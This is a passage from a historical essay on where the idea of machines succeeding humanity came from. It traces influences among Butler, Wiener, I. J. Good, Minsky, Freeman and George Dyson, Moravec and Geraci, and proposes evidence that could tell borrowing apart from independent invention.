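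Wiener (1960) came closer to Butler's subject in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*. He complained that people dismissed Butler's predictions because they assumed a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His counterexample was a draughts program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He added that a fast machine may do its damage before anyone understands what it is doing, and that a slave can't be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He wrote that "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler" comes nearer as machines improve.

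These arguments are Wiener's own. He pointed out that the machines Butler knew had power but could not think or communicate. He also seems to have quoted Butler from memory, since in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) he could not remember whether Butler or Bernard Shaw had said that a hen is merely an egg's way of making another egg. (It was Butler, in *Life and Habit*.) So although the chain from Butler to Wiener to Clarke is documented, Clarke's warning about speed came from Wiener, not Butler.

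### Good's change of mind

I. J. Good, a British statistician, broke German codes with Turing during the war, and the two men talked about intelligent machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on AI often cite him. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and Muehlhauser (2012) included Good's papers in a timeline of early ideas about the risks of AI.

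Butler's idea could have reached Good through Turing, who knew *Erewhon* and talked to Good. But Good gave a different account of where his idea came from. According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he told an interviewer in 1996 that he had written the 1965 paper after studying artificial neural networks, which learn by strengthening the connections between simple units. He had read the psychologist Donald Hebb's work on the brain, and IBM had asked him to assess the Perceptron, an early neural network machine.

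Campbell imagined machines that improve themselves before Good did. In his 1935 story "The Machine", the builders of a thinking machine set it to work making better versions of itself. Geraci and Robinson note that Good advised his readers to take science fiction seriously, so he evidently read some, but nobody has shown that he read Campbell.

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already described the explosion. He wrote that it might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. He sounded more hopeful in his 1965 paper, which he opened by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He called this machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep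 it under control". Many people who quote the passage omit that condition, including Gray (2023) in *The human era is ending*.

In 1998 Good wrote a short third-person biography of himself for an award ceremony, in which he said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared us to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony. Barrat found it only after Good's death, among papers he got from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. Gray attributes Good's reversal to a fear that machines would rewrite their own programs until they escaped our control. That fear may have contributed, but in the passage Gray quotes, Good blames competition between countries.

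The change from one word to the other is smaller than it looks, because Good had named extermination as a possible outcome almost forty years earlier. He had since lost confidence that people would take enough care to avoid it. He first wanted machines that would save people and later feared that they wouldn't, but he never welcomed our replacement.

### The advisers on *2001* and Freeman Dyson's debts

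Good and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. In Clarke's novel, HAL exists because "Minsky and Good" discovered how neural networks could generate themselves. In this case, ideas passed from researchers to a novelist.

In a 1994 essay in Scientific American, Minsky argued that robots will inherit the Earth, but that they will be our children. Clarke had argued three decades earlier that machines would succeed us, and the two men knew each other, but that doesn't show whether either persuaded the other. Minsky had been working on machine intelligence since before Clarke's essay, and Campbell and Moravec had also called machines our children.

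The physicist Freeman Dyson was unusually open about his influences. In 1960 he suggested that astronomers look for civilisations that had surrounded their stars with structures to capture the light. His short paper did not mention Stapledon, but in his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) he said he had taken the idea from Stapledon's *Star Maker*, which he had found in a tattered copy at Paddington Station in 1945. Dyson also gave a lecture in Bernal's honour in 1972 and named it after Bernal's book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*.

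These acknowledgements are good evidence that Stapledon and Bernal influenced ideas about living in space, but much weaker evidence that they influenced ideas about machine successors. Dyson was not an AI researcher, and in his lecture he looked forward to genetically engineered trees that would grow on comets and shelter people.

### Moravec and George Dyson

Hans Moravec did more than any other researcher to turn succession into a programme. Geraci and Robinson credit his writings, which Ray Kurzweil popularised, with setting the direction of this kind of thinking about AI. In a 1978 article for the science-fiction magazine *Analog* and then in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that computers were improving so fast that they would match and then surpass human minds, and that people could either join them by transferring their minds to machines or be left behind. Richard Sutton quoted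 him in a 2023 talk on succession.

Moravec's chief precedent in *Mind Children* comes from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals and that organic molecules later displaced them. Moravec reasoned that if one material could take over from another at the beginning of life, it could happen again. His argument doesn't rely on Butler, though anyone who read Turing's 1950 paper to the end would have seen Butler's name.

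Moravec also suggested that future machines might bring back the dead by simulating the past in enough detail. Fedorov had wanted to raise the dead a century earlier, but Moravec seems not to have known of him.

*Analog* may be a better clue to Moravec's reading. Under its earlier name, *Astounding*, it had published Campbell's "The Machine", and Campbell then edited the magazine for more than thirty years. Moravec was therefore writing for readers who were long familiar with stories about machines that outgrow their makers. The magazine is a likely source for him, but this doesn't show that he read any particular story in it. He was certainly interested in Vinge, since he kept a copy of Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) on his website.

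George Dyson, a historian of technology and Freeman Dyson's son, reintroduced Butler to people interested in computers with *Darwin among the Machines* (1997). The book takes its title from Butler's letter, discusses Good, and has a chapter named after *Last and First Men*. Dyson's best-known line is that human beings, nature and machines are playing a game, and that nature is probably on the side of the machines. Joy (2000) quoted it alongside passages from Moravec in the Wired article *Why the future doesn't need us*.

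The blogger at Rough Type had long known of Butler's letter, mainly from the quotations in Dyson's book, before reading it in full. By January 2025 the letter was in the news again, and Slashdot reproduced the headline *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, though Butler himself had called the theory absurd. Dyson's book appeared nine years after *Mind Children*, so it can't have shaped Moravec's case there. Many people in AI probably came across Butler only after they had formed their own opinions about machine successors, and then claimed him as a precursor.

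### An idea that several people could have had

Perhaps most of these writers did not need earlier thinkers to give them the idea. Anyone who believes that clever creatures evolved from simple ones, and who sees machines improving every year, may wonder whether machines will overtake us.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, by Taylor and Dorin, provides some of the best evidence for this. It quotes Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator marvelled at "machines making machines" in Manchester fifteen years before the *Origin*. Marshall added natural selection to this idea around 1867. Butler had already published a version of his argument in London, so Marshall could have seen it, but nothing suggests that he did. When someone asks George Eliot's narrator where he got such ideas, he says that they seem to be "flying around in the air". E. M. Forster, however, acknowledged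 Butler's influence on his work, which includes "The Machine Stops" (1909), a story about people who live underground and depend on a machine for everything until it breaks down.

Taylor and Dorin say the present debate continues a conversation more than 150 years old. That description fits Forster well but not Marshall, whose paper hardly anyone knew.

More recent writers have also found their own ideas in older work. A contributor to Less Wrong, the rationalists' website, was "struck by the strong overlap" between the site's discussions of AI risk and Norbert Wiener's paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas notes that the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described evolution by the merging of smaller units in much the same terms in the 1970s. Such surprises are weaker evidence of independent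 invention than they seem, because someone who has never read Wiener may still have absorbed his ideas from Clarke or from a film.

Repeated invention also explains only part of successionism. Evolution and improving machines suggest that something may replace us and that it may be a machine, but not that we should be pleased. Turing, Wiener and Good all expected machines to surpass us in at least some ways, but Wiener thought this would be a catastrophe and Good came to fear it. Gonçalves believes that Turing hoped intelligent machines would take power away from complacent intellectuals, which is a much more limited hope than that they would replace humanity.

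### Geraci's religious pattern

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, offers an explanation that does account for the welcome given to machine successors. He argues that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the whole structure of their forecasts, including the hope of a glorious new world, from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both the forecasts and the religious writings divide the world in two, which for Moravec and Kurzweil means mind and body or software and hardware. Both express distress at the present state of things, in the forecasts because we learn slowly and die. Both expect people to enter the new world in transformed bodies, which in the forecasts means as minds uploaded to machines.

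The pattern fits Moravec's hopes for uploading well, but it fits Turing and Wiener badly because neither promises salvation, which is what made the original apocalypse attractive. It fits the bleaker kind of successionism badly for the same reason, since machines inherit the universe and no humans go with them.

Geraci has also not shown that the pattern came from religion. People who dislike dying might want a better body without having read the Book of Revelation. Religious language is also weak evidence of religious influence. When Good, an atheist from a Jewish family, wrote that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image", he was joking about Genesis, and the joke doesn't show that he got his theory from it. Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for overlooking the history and politics of race and colonialism. Most writers in this history grew up among Christians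 or Jews, so that background can't by itself explain why some of them welcomed machine successors and most did not.

### Evidence that could decide between them

For Turing, the most useful discovery would be a letter, a notebook or an annotated copy of *Erewhon* from before 1947. It would show whether the novel helped him reach the idea or only gave him a name for it afterwards. For Moravec, the most useful discoveries would be drafts of the 1978 article, his letters to the editors of *Analog*, and a record of what he read as a young man. The drafts might also show whether he welcomed machine descendants from the start or only after deciding they were inevitable.

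Odd details are better evidence of borrowing than general ideas are. Scholars often work out which manuscript a scribe copied by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same strange error independently. Likewise, many people could think of machines taking over, but hardly anyone would think of Butler's example of the bump under a tobacco pipe. An early computer scientist who used it without naming him would almost certainly have read him, or read someone who had.

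To support the view that the idea was invented repeatedly, historians would need early statements of it by people who could not have known Butler's work, even at second hand. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, the language in which Butler's work was easiest to find. A Japanese or Russian magazine story published before anyone had translated *Erewhon* would be stronger evidence than another American one.

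If Geraci's explanation is right, researchers raised outside Judaism and Christianity should be less likely to combine machine successors with immortality and a transformed universe. The fairest test would use people who wrote before *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, since later writers could have learned the combination from Moravec. If those raised outside the two religions described the same future as often as those raised within them, religious background would explain little.
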